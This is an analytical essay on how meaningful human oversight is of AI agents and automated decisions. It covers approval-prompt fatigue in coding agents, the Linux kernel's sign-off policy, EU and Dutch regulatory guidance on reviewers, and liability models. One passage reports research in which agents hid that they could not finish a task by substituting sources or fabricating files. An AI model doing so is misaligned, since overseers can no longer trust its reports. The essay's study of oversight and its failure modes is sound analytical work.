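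Many users had already reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with no permission checks. In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. The agent now goes back to asking the user for approval only if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

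Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of single prompts. In many of these cases, they have probably just changed their minds about how to do the job, not found a danger. Even so, the rejections show that the same people who accept nearly every command often change the result when asked about something they understand and care about.

### Has attention decayed or moved?

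Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.

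Anthropic concludes that supervision has moved to where it is more useful. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which in Baum and Laux's terms replaces a gate with a switch. Anthropic argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Over the last months of 2025, its own engineers went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that some of their growing trust was justified.

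The figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, in which people get tired of prompts, switch them off, and interrupt mainly when the agent annoys them. A subheading in The Decoder notes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". At an interruption rate of 9 percent, 91 percent of turns go uninterrupted. Turns may also contain more actions when the agent doesn't have to wait for approval, so interruptions per action could have fallen even as interruptions per turn rose.

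Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. They are supervising the quality of the work, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons for interrupting. That may only mean that dangerous actions are rare.

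An interruption also has to come in time. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. Someone who notices a mistake in one of the other actions a minute later can usually undo it. But the sample contained nearly a million actions, so the estimate amounts to about 8,000 irreversible ones, and a person watching the agent may see such an action only after it has happened.

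People were also less involved when customers' agents did harder work. They appeared to be involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent of actions on the most complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It could not see reviews that customers did later in their own systems, so the true shares may be higher.

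To choose between the two readings, researchers would have to plant errors in long, unprompted sessions, count how many the users stop in time, and check whether experienced users stop more of them than beginners. The tester study did this for single prompts, but nobody has published an equivalent for people who watch an agent and interrupt it.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument covers both the work as it is now and its effects over time.

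An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing its consequences. The material they would need to read includes the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose, the instructions it gave them, and its messages to other agents. It is long and technical, and the agent produces it faster than anyone can read it. So people take shortcuts. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or writes a test that misses a fault in the code.

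People who delegate a task get less practice at it. In her 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues build on this, adding that beginners who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill to check the agent's work.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. This could happen if developers treat approval as a sign of good work, even if none of them wants inattentive users.

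The evidence for these claims is uneven. The shortcuts and the fatigue are well supported, and the tester study, published the same month, fits them closely. But a decline over 50 prompts shows that people get tired, which a night's sleep may cure, not that they have lost a skill. For evidence of lasting damage, Mitchell and colleagues rely on developers' accounts of their own experience and on studies of other kinds of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present the feedback loop as a risk and have not measured it.

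They answer three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.
- *Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.* They agree that tools would help, but people seldom read explanations closely, and no interface prevents fatigue in someone who works for hours without a break.
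- *Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.* They consider this an assumption about future systems, and note that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. If developers align agents by training them on the approval of inattentive users, they would be relying on the faculty that has weakened.

The reply to the last objection is weaker against an automated check like Anthropic's, which can recognise a dangerous command without the user's approval. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, along with fewer but more important approvals and reviews of whole batches of related actions. But while Anthropic presents its check as a substitute for most approvals, Mitchell and colleagues want these measures to save people's attention for the approvals that matter, and would add deliberate friction at important moments to keep people thinking.

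### The "Signed-off-by" line in Linux

Every contribution to the Linux kernel must include a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Under the project's policy, AI agents "MUST NOT" add this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility for the code.

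The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated contributions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The project introduced a second line for this disclosure, "Assisted-by", which at first named the model.

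The developers then argued for months about that second line. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, recalled that recording the model would help the project find affected code if a court ruled against the model's maker over copyright, or if the model turned out to produce a certain kind of security flaw more often. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep the line because he reviews a patch (a proposed change) differently if a model helped to write it. Another developer called the line noise. In July, Corbet circulated a version that replaced the model's name with "LLM", partly because developers disliked advertising AI companies for free. He said at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines.

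Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October only about 10 percent of the 18,533 changes in the next release carried the line, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported dropping the requirement, and the current documentation no longer contains it. According to a passage from the news site LWN in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the covering message rather than the permanent record. Anyone looking for affected code in ten years would therefore have to search old emails.

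So the project kept the human signature and gave up on recording what the AI did, because maintainers can see at once if a signature is missing but can't reliably tell when a contributor hasn't disclosed using AI.

### What can a signer certify?

A signer of the Developer Certificate of Origin certifies a contribution on one of three grounds: they created at least part of it and have the right to submit it; it is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence; or another person certified it to them and they are passing it on unchanged. An agent can't certify anything, so someone who forwards its code can't rely on the third ground.

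A programmer who found the bug, rejected two of the agent's fixes and rewrote part of the last one can truthfully claim to have created the patch in part. That claim is doubtful for someone who typed one request and took the first answer. The US Copyright Office would not regard a prompt alone as authorship, but "created" may have a looser meaning in the certificate, which is an assurance to the project and not a copyright registration. A patch that a model wrote in one go ends up with the same signature as one that its submitter carefully reviewed. A contributor to the mailing list debate distinguished between these two kinds of patch and asked where the project drew the line.

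Even a careful signer will find it difficult to certify the right to submit code written by a model. The model might reproduce a passage from a program with an incompatible licence, and a signer who reads every line won't notice unless they recognise it. Human programmers can also copy from memory without realising it, but they know where they have worked and what they have read. A signer who used a model can honestly say that they know of no one else's claim to the code, but not that they have traced its origin.

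*Corporate Linux*, a critical blog post, predicts that nobody will be able to enforce the Linux kernel's licence in the United States once the kernel includes AI-generated code, which has no copyright there, and nobody can tell which parts those are. That seems exaggerated, because the kernel contains decades of code that people wrote before these tools existed, and newer patches do not remove the copyright in that code. The argument is stronger for a new program that agents wrote almost entirely.

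The duty to read the code comes from the project's AI policy, and the certificate doesn't mention it. A contributor who signs a patch without reading it therefore breaks the policy, but may not have made a false statement about where the code came from. Anyone can also truthfully take responsibility for code they have never seen, because taking responsibility is a promise about the future.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, cares mainly about whether developers understand what they submit. He rejects rules against particular tools, and joked that the project might as well ban compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Hardly any programmer reads a compiler's output, but the code they did read determines what that output must do, because a compiler follows the definition of the programming language. A request in English determines an AI model's output much less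 closely, so reading the request isn't enough for someone who signs off on the resulting code.

A signer's understanding of a patch is also easier to test than the patch's origin. A maintainer can ask why the patch takes a lock in one place and not another, and if the signer has to put the question to the agent, that suggests they don't understand the patch. Kernel maintainers, unlike a patent office, have a strong interest in asking, because they will have to maintain the code. They may not have time to ask often. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports on a release in which one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. The project now uses AI for review too. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes how several models examine each patch, partly to filter out one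 another's fabrications. One model may therefore write a patch, a person may sign it, and other models may review it before a maintainer looks at it.

### Why agents strain the legal tests

Tests of meaningful involvement assume that there is a decision and an identifiable moment when a person took part in it. Britain's Article 22A, for example, asks about human involvement "in the taking of the decision". Suppose an employer tells an agent to find candidates for a job. The agent chooses where to search, drops people whose profiles are incomplete, ranks the rest and drafts invitations to the top ten. A manager reads all ten profiles carefully and removes two. The manager was meaningfully involved in choosing the remaining eight, but had no part in excluding the people the agent dropped earlier and may not know they exist. A regulator would have to decide which of the agent's steps counted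 as decisions before asking whether a human took part in them.

The manager also depends on the agent's account of its work. A bank employee reviewing a credit score gets the applicant's file from a source other than the scoring system, but an agent often collects the material, acts on it and then writes the summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed that they could not complete a task, for instance by substituting a different source for one they couldn't reach or by fabricating a file. The kernel's rule that an assistant must state what it could not test addresses the same problem, but the assistant writes that statement. A reviewer can compare it with a log that ordinary software recorded, if there is one and they have time to read it.

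People who approve an agent's actions have little time for each one because there are so many. Anthropic says that developers get prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts will need an hour and 40 minutes. At five seconds each, they will need about 17 minutes, which leaves more time for other work. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects people overseeing high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias, but that awareness doesn't give them more time to review each action.

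An organisation could ask for approval less often, and the data on plans suggest that people would then take each request more seriously. But an employer who has to show that a person considered every decision may instead add a prompt for every step. The record of approvals could then be complete even though the person giving them stopped reading the prompts after the first 50.

### Responsibility and prevention

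An approval prompt can establish who answers for an action, and it can stop the action if it is harmful. In the tester study, the prompts established who answered for the command every time, since the record would show that a named person had approved or refused it. They stopped the harmful action in about one case in seven.

Assigning responsibility has some value in itself. When a kernel patch causes crashes, the maintainers know whom to contact. Contributors who keep submitting bad patches lose the trust of people whose cooperation they need, so they have a reason to check their work before they sign. It can also be fair to hold contributors responsible for code they haven't read, because they chose to use an agent, could have reviewed the code for as long as they liked, and didn't have to submit the patch.

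An employee whose manager expects them to run several agents at once has much less choice. If they approve a command that deletes a customer database, the log will show their name and the time, but not the 80 harmless approval prompts that came before it or the deadline they were working to. The employer and the agent's developer will both benefit from being able to blame the person who clicked "approve". Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone.

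Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. That is sensible if people read more carefully when more is at stake. The tester study couldn't show whether they do, because the testers had nothing at stake.

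## Proposed remedies: stricter tests, moved responsibility, or no human requirement

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and an employee must sign each one before it takes effect. The office can allow 20 seconds or ten minutes per review, and reviewers never change a correct decision. These figures are invented.

| Time per review | Total time | Errors caught | Errors left | Hours per error caught |
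|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 2 | 48 | 2.8 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 30 | 20 | 5.6 |

The shorter and longer reviews both satisfy a rule that requires only a signature. The longer one takes about 161 extra hours and catches 28 more errors, so it saves the office money only if each error costs more than about 5.8 hours of a reviewer's time. An applicant may lose a flat or a job because of a wrong refusal, but the office loses nothing if the applicant never complains. A manager who looks only at the hours spent per error caught would think the shorter review more efficient.

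### Testing the reviewer

Some regulators have spelled out what a reviewer needs. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) tells organisations to check whether the reviewer has the power to change the decision, the training to evaluate it, the independence to disagree, and the means, including information and time. It gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which would require reading 21 pages a minute.

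*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide from the Dutch authority, the AP, covers similar ground. The AP published a draft in March 2025 and completed the guide in July. In the draft, the AP sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. It also asks whether reviewers know how to use their powers. In one example, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system.

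These tests would rule out 20-second reviews of long files. But a reviewer with ten minutes may not use the time well, so someone has to check the results too. The AP suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading data or wrong outputs to see whether they object. Suppose the office plants 20 wrong recommendations among its files. At the detection rates in the example, the hurried reviewers would catch about one and the careful ones about 12. The hurried team would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of catching five or more.

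Auditing finished decisions takes more work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, mentions a sample of 10 percent in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). In the example, a sample of 100 decisions would contain about five errors after the short review and two after the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Auditors would also have to work out the right answer in every sampled case, whereas the office already knows which errors it planted.

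Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones, since any reviewer would notice an applicant aged 200. The office also has to withdraw them before they affect a real person. The AP suggests keeping reviewers alert by mixing some randomly chosen people into a list of those the software flagged, so reviewers can't assume everyone on it deserves investigation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the software as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

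Monitoring can also make reviewers less independent. The AP describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain them. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. An organisation that questions only overrides teaches its reviewers to agree with the algorithm, so it needs to examine agreements at least as closely.

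Reviewing more cases can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as an AI agent's safety filter sends them more actions to approve. If the filter sends too few, dangerous actions go through unchecked. If it sends too many, the reviewer starts approving everything. In the model, oversight is safest when the reviewer sees only some of the actions, but this result assumes that people tire steadily as their workload grows and is not based on measurements of real reviewers. An office with 1,000 files and 40 hours to review them could spend ten minutes on each of 240 doubtful files, or less than two and a half minutes on every file. Reviewing only the doubtful files may catch more errors if the office can tell which ones they are, but then no human decides the other 760 people's cases.

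An organisation may know little about its own reviewers, as the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) shows. It uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. According to the AP's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the Belastingdienst reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of these tools and none for almost 15 percent. The AP told it to find out whether the involvement was meaningful and asked for a plan by December 2025. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed the AP's serious concerns, including that meaningful involvement was sometimes missing or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

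None of this guidance requires organisations to test reviewers by planting errors. The EDPS says its checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal compliance tool, and the AP says its guide is not a checklist. An office can therefore adopt the easier parts, such as a training course, and skip the test that would show whether the training worked. Regulators could address this by requiring organisations to report the results of such tests.

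### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against automation bias, read its results correctly, reject or reverse a result, and shut the system down. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with suitable skills, training and authority.

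Bauer stresses that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. If the office's software showed employees only a score and an "approve" button, it would fail this requirement however many people signed. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk similarly say that adding a person does not take a system out of that class if the person can't overturn its output.

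The Act is stricter about biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

A well-designed system can still have nominal reviewers. Software that displays the whole file, explains the score and has a clear "reject" button may satisfy Article 14 even if the office allows only 20 seconds for each decision. The office would be at fault, not the software company. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. It also finds that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias is hard to enforce.

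Whether oversight is "effective" is also hard to test. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that definition, a review that removes 60 percent of errors clearly qualifies and one that removes 4 percent barely does, but Article 14 sets no percentage. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such a requirement. Bauer adds that regulators can see procedures, such as whom a company appointed and trained, but these are a poor guide to what the overseers can do.

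Researchers have started to turn the article into more specific questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks, for instance, how a recruiter logs overrides, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers can adjust a ranking or correct a CV that the software misread. An employer could give good answers to all of these and still have managers who never open a low-ranked application, so testing managers with planted errors would be useful here too.

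The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions still apply, so a European lender or employer can't treat the delay as permission to use nominal reviewers.

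### Responsibility for whoever shapes the result

If the person who signs has little influence, the law can put the duties on someone who has more, as the CJEU did when it treated SCHUFA's score as a decision. In the example, the software's developer and the manager who allowed 20 seconds for each file both affect the number of errors more than any reviewer does. The AP says an organisation must keep ultimate responsibility for its use of an algorithm and must not make reviewers responsible for overseeing the whole process.

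The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation. If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat and oversee the system as though it made the decisions by itself. This is a technical recommendation, not an interpretation of the law. If legislators adopted it, organisations would gain much less from adding a signature, because they would have the same duties with or without it.

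Making the office pay for its errors would also give it a reason to review cases for longer, but only to the extent that people can prove those errors. If one victim in 20 complains and wins, each successful complaint must cost the office about 3,450 euros (about 115 reviewer-hours at 30 euros an hour) before the longer review pays for itself. German courts awarded 1,000 to 3,000 euros in the SCHUFA cases, which would not have been enough.

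Rules that make errors easier to prove can be as effective as higher damages, because doubling the share of victims who succeed has the same effect on the office as doubling what each receives. Bauer notes that the EU revised its Product Liability Directive to include duties to disclose evidence, and a presumption in the claimant's favour when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Since it covers defective products, it is more likely to help an injured patient than someone who was refused a loan.

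Which party is liable also matters. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a formal model in which doctors face liability for relying on AI with a disadvantaged group of patients, for whom accuracy is more expensive to achieve. As liability rises, doctors first use the AI less for these patients, whom the law was meant to protect. Beyond a certain level of liability, the developer finds it worthwhile to improve the AI's accuracy for this group, and doctors use it more.

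In the model, the doctor's liability affects the developer only by reducing use of the product. Making the developer liable would affect it directly, but a doctor who faced no liability would have less reason to notice when the AI is wrong about the patient in front of them. A sensible division would make each party answer for what it controls: the developer for the software's accuracy, the hospital for the doctor's workload, and the doctor for ignoring evidence that they had time to read.

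### When higher penalties stop helping

Game theorists have found that threatening overseers with larger penalties may not make them more careful, a result they call the "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds it in a model where one AI system solves problems and another audits the answers. The same reasoning can apply to an employee who reviews files and a manager who occasionally checks them.

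Suppose a careful review takes effort worth *c* to the employee, the manager audits a share *p* of the files, and the employee pays a fine *F* for each file the manager catches them skimming. Skimming is worthwhile for the employee if the expected fine, *p* × *F*, is less than *c*. An audit costs the manager *k* and brings a benefit *g* if it exposes a skimmed file, so it is worthwhile only if the share of files the employee skims, *q*, is greater than *k*/*g*.

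The two settle where neither gains by changing their behaviour:

*p* = *c*/*F* and *q* = *k*/*g*

If *c* is 5 euros and the fine *F* is 100, the manager audits 5 percent of the files. If an audit costs 10 euros and exposing a skimmed file is worth 50, the employee skims 20 percent of them. If the fine doubles to 200 euros, the manager saves money by auditing only 2.5 percent of the files, but the employee still skims 20 percent, because *F* does not affect *q*.

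This depends on the strong assumptions that the manager and the employee respond only to costs, know each other's costs, and can adjust freely. If a regulator required the manager to audit 5 percent of files regardless of the fine, any fine above 100 euros would make careful review the cheaper choice for the employee. The same paper cites a finding by Rahman that occasional, deliberately induced violations can keep a monitor honest even when monitoring is costly and nobody else can see what the monitor sees. Both results support fixed rates of auditing and planted errors rather than ever larger fines.

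Bauer's model, published in September 2026, deals with a different kind of penalty, which a company promises to its clients. The company sells AI-assisted work and says that competent people are ready to rescue the job if the AI fails. Clients can't see whether these people are competent, so the company promises to pay a sum, *L*, if the job fails and the client can prove it. This promise would be too expensive for a company that only pretended to have competent people, so making it helps an honest company stand out.

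Let *v* be the value of the job and θ the probability that the client can prove a failure. The promise works only if it meets three conditions:

- *L* is at least *v*/θ, so that clients are fully compensated on average.
- *L* is no more than the company can pay.
- *L* is no more than *m* × *v*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

If clients can prove half of all failures, the company has to promise to pay at least 200,000 euros for a proven failure on a job worth 100,000. Promising a million makes no difference if courts will enforce only 150,000 or the company has only that much. Failures are also harder to prove when the AI and the tool that checks its work use the same underlying model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

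Bauer then lets the courts' limit depend on market expectations. In the model, courts enforce more than the actual loss only if they recognise the upkeep of human capability as an interest worth protecting, and they recognise it only if the amount the market expects them to enforce is enough to distinguish real capability from pretence. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, the promises can't show which capability is real, so the courts see no interest to protect and award only the actual loss.

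In Bauer's model, with figures chosen to represent England, expectations above 1.77 times the loss rise to four times the loss, and those below it fall to the loss itself. A shortage of insurance can push expectations below that point. If companies can pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations collapse and do not recover when insurance returns.

The second part is speculative. Bauer calibrated the figures instead of estimating them from data, knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, and runs a compliance firm. The three conditions are more solid, since nobody can collect a penalty that a court won't enforce or a company can't pay. The model doesn't cover fines on individual reviewers, but an employee would be able to pay much less than a company.

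### Doing without the human

Some American patent lawyers propose that Congress let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. Their amendments would replace "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", allow legal and equitable owners to file, and remove the inventor's oath. They argue that companies worried about invalid patents will otherwise keep AI-generated molecules secret, so other researchers will learn nothing from them.

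Under the proposal, no patent could fail because there was no human to name as inventor. Conception reports and minimum numbers of prompts would also become unnecessary. The change would remove little protection, because naming an inventor, unlike requiring a benefits reviewer's signature, was never meant to catch mistakes in a decision. Examiners would still check whether the molecule was new and not obvious.

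Naming a human inventor helps establish who owns an invention. Without that requirement, the law would need a separate definition of "owner" for cases such as a company's engineer using another firm's model and a laboratory testing the results, because contracts may not settle the question. Chemists who did have the decisive idea could lose credit for it if their employer no longer had to name them. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant exclusive rights to "inventors", so opponents would probably challenge a law that allowed patents without one. Congress could reduce some of these problems by letting applicants state that no human conceived the invention while still requiring them to name any human who did.

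Britain has partly dropped the human requirement for decisions about people. The law firm Shoosmiths explained the change to London's councils in *Humans in the lead* (January 2026). The old prohibition on solely automated decisions gave councils an incentive to put a person into the process. That incentive has largely gone because councils can now automate many decisions openly, and the human's main role becomes reviewing decisions afterwards. Councils must still explain the logic of a decision, which Shoosmiths thinks may discourage some of them from automating.

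Suppose all 50 errors in the example are wrong refusals, and ten of the people affected complain, along with 30 people who were correctly refused. Reviewing these 40 files for half an hour each takes 20 hours. If the reviewers correct eight of the ten errors, the review takes 2.5 hours per error corrected, less than half as long as the ten-minute review of every file. But 42 people still have a wrong decision, compared with 20 after the full review.

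Whether that is acceptable depends on what the office does with the 147 hours it saves. If its staff studied a random sample of decisions and found a software fault that caused 25 of the errors, repairing it would help people in this batch and later ones who never complain. The EDPS similarly says that organisations should not use software that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm until they have dealt with the risks. If the office doesn't use the time to find and fix errors, most of the people it wrongly refused are no better off than with the nominal signature, except that they know a machine decided.

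Nominal reviewers could also return under British law. Shoosmiths notes that ministers can declare which activities count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use that power to require careful review or to accept a cursory one.

### Keeping a named person

Naming a person may be worthwhile even if they contribute little to each result. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to know whom to ask, and a regulator needs someone who must produce the records and answer questions about them. Software can't attend a hearing, pay a fine or have a duty to stop its own use. A company can attend hearings and pay fines through its representatives, but if no particular person has the job of watching the system, each department may assume that another is doing it.

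People may also be more careful when their name is on a decision, because having to defend it in public gives them a reason to think about the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which recommends leaving the final verdict on an agent's work with a named person, cites research in which people engaged more with AI output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

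The objection is that blaming people who lack control is unfair and deters nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a person in the loop may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. Punishing such a person makes them a moral crumple zone and leaves the next decision just as likely to be wrong. It may also make the process worse. The EDPS observes that operators sometimes follow a system because they fear the consequences of wrongly overriding it.

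This is a good objection to blaming the reviewer, but not to naming someone. A law can require a person to answer questions, keep records and suspend a faulty system without making them personally liable for every mistake the system makes. The EDPS recommends responding to failures by looking for causes rather than scapegoats. Liability for a particular error could then depend on whether the person had the means to prevent it.

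It also matters whose name goes on the form. In the example, no penalty could make the reviewers spend 161 more hours, because they don't decide how much time they have. The manager who set the 20-second limit could allow that time or switch the software off, and so is more responsible than the employee who signed.
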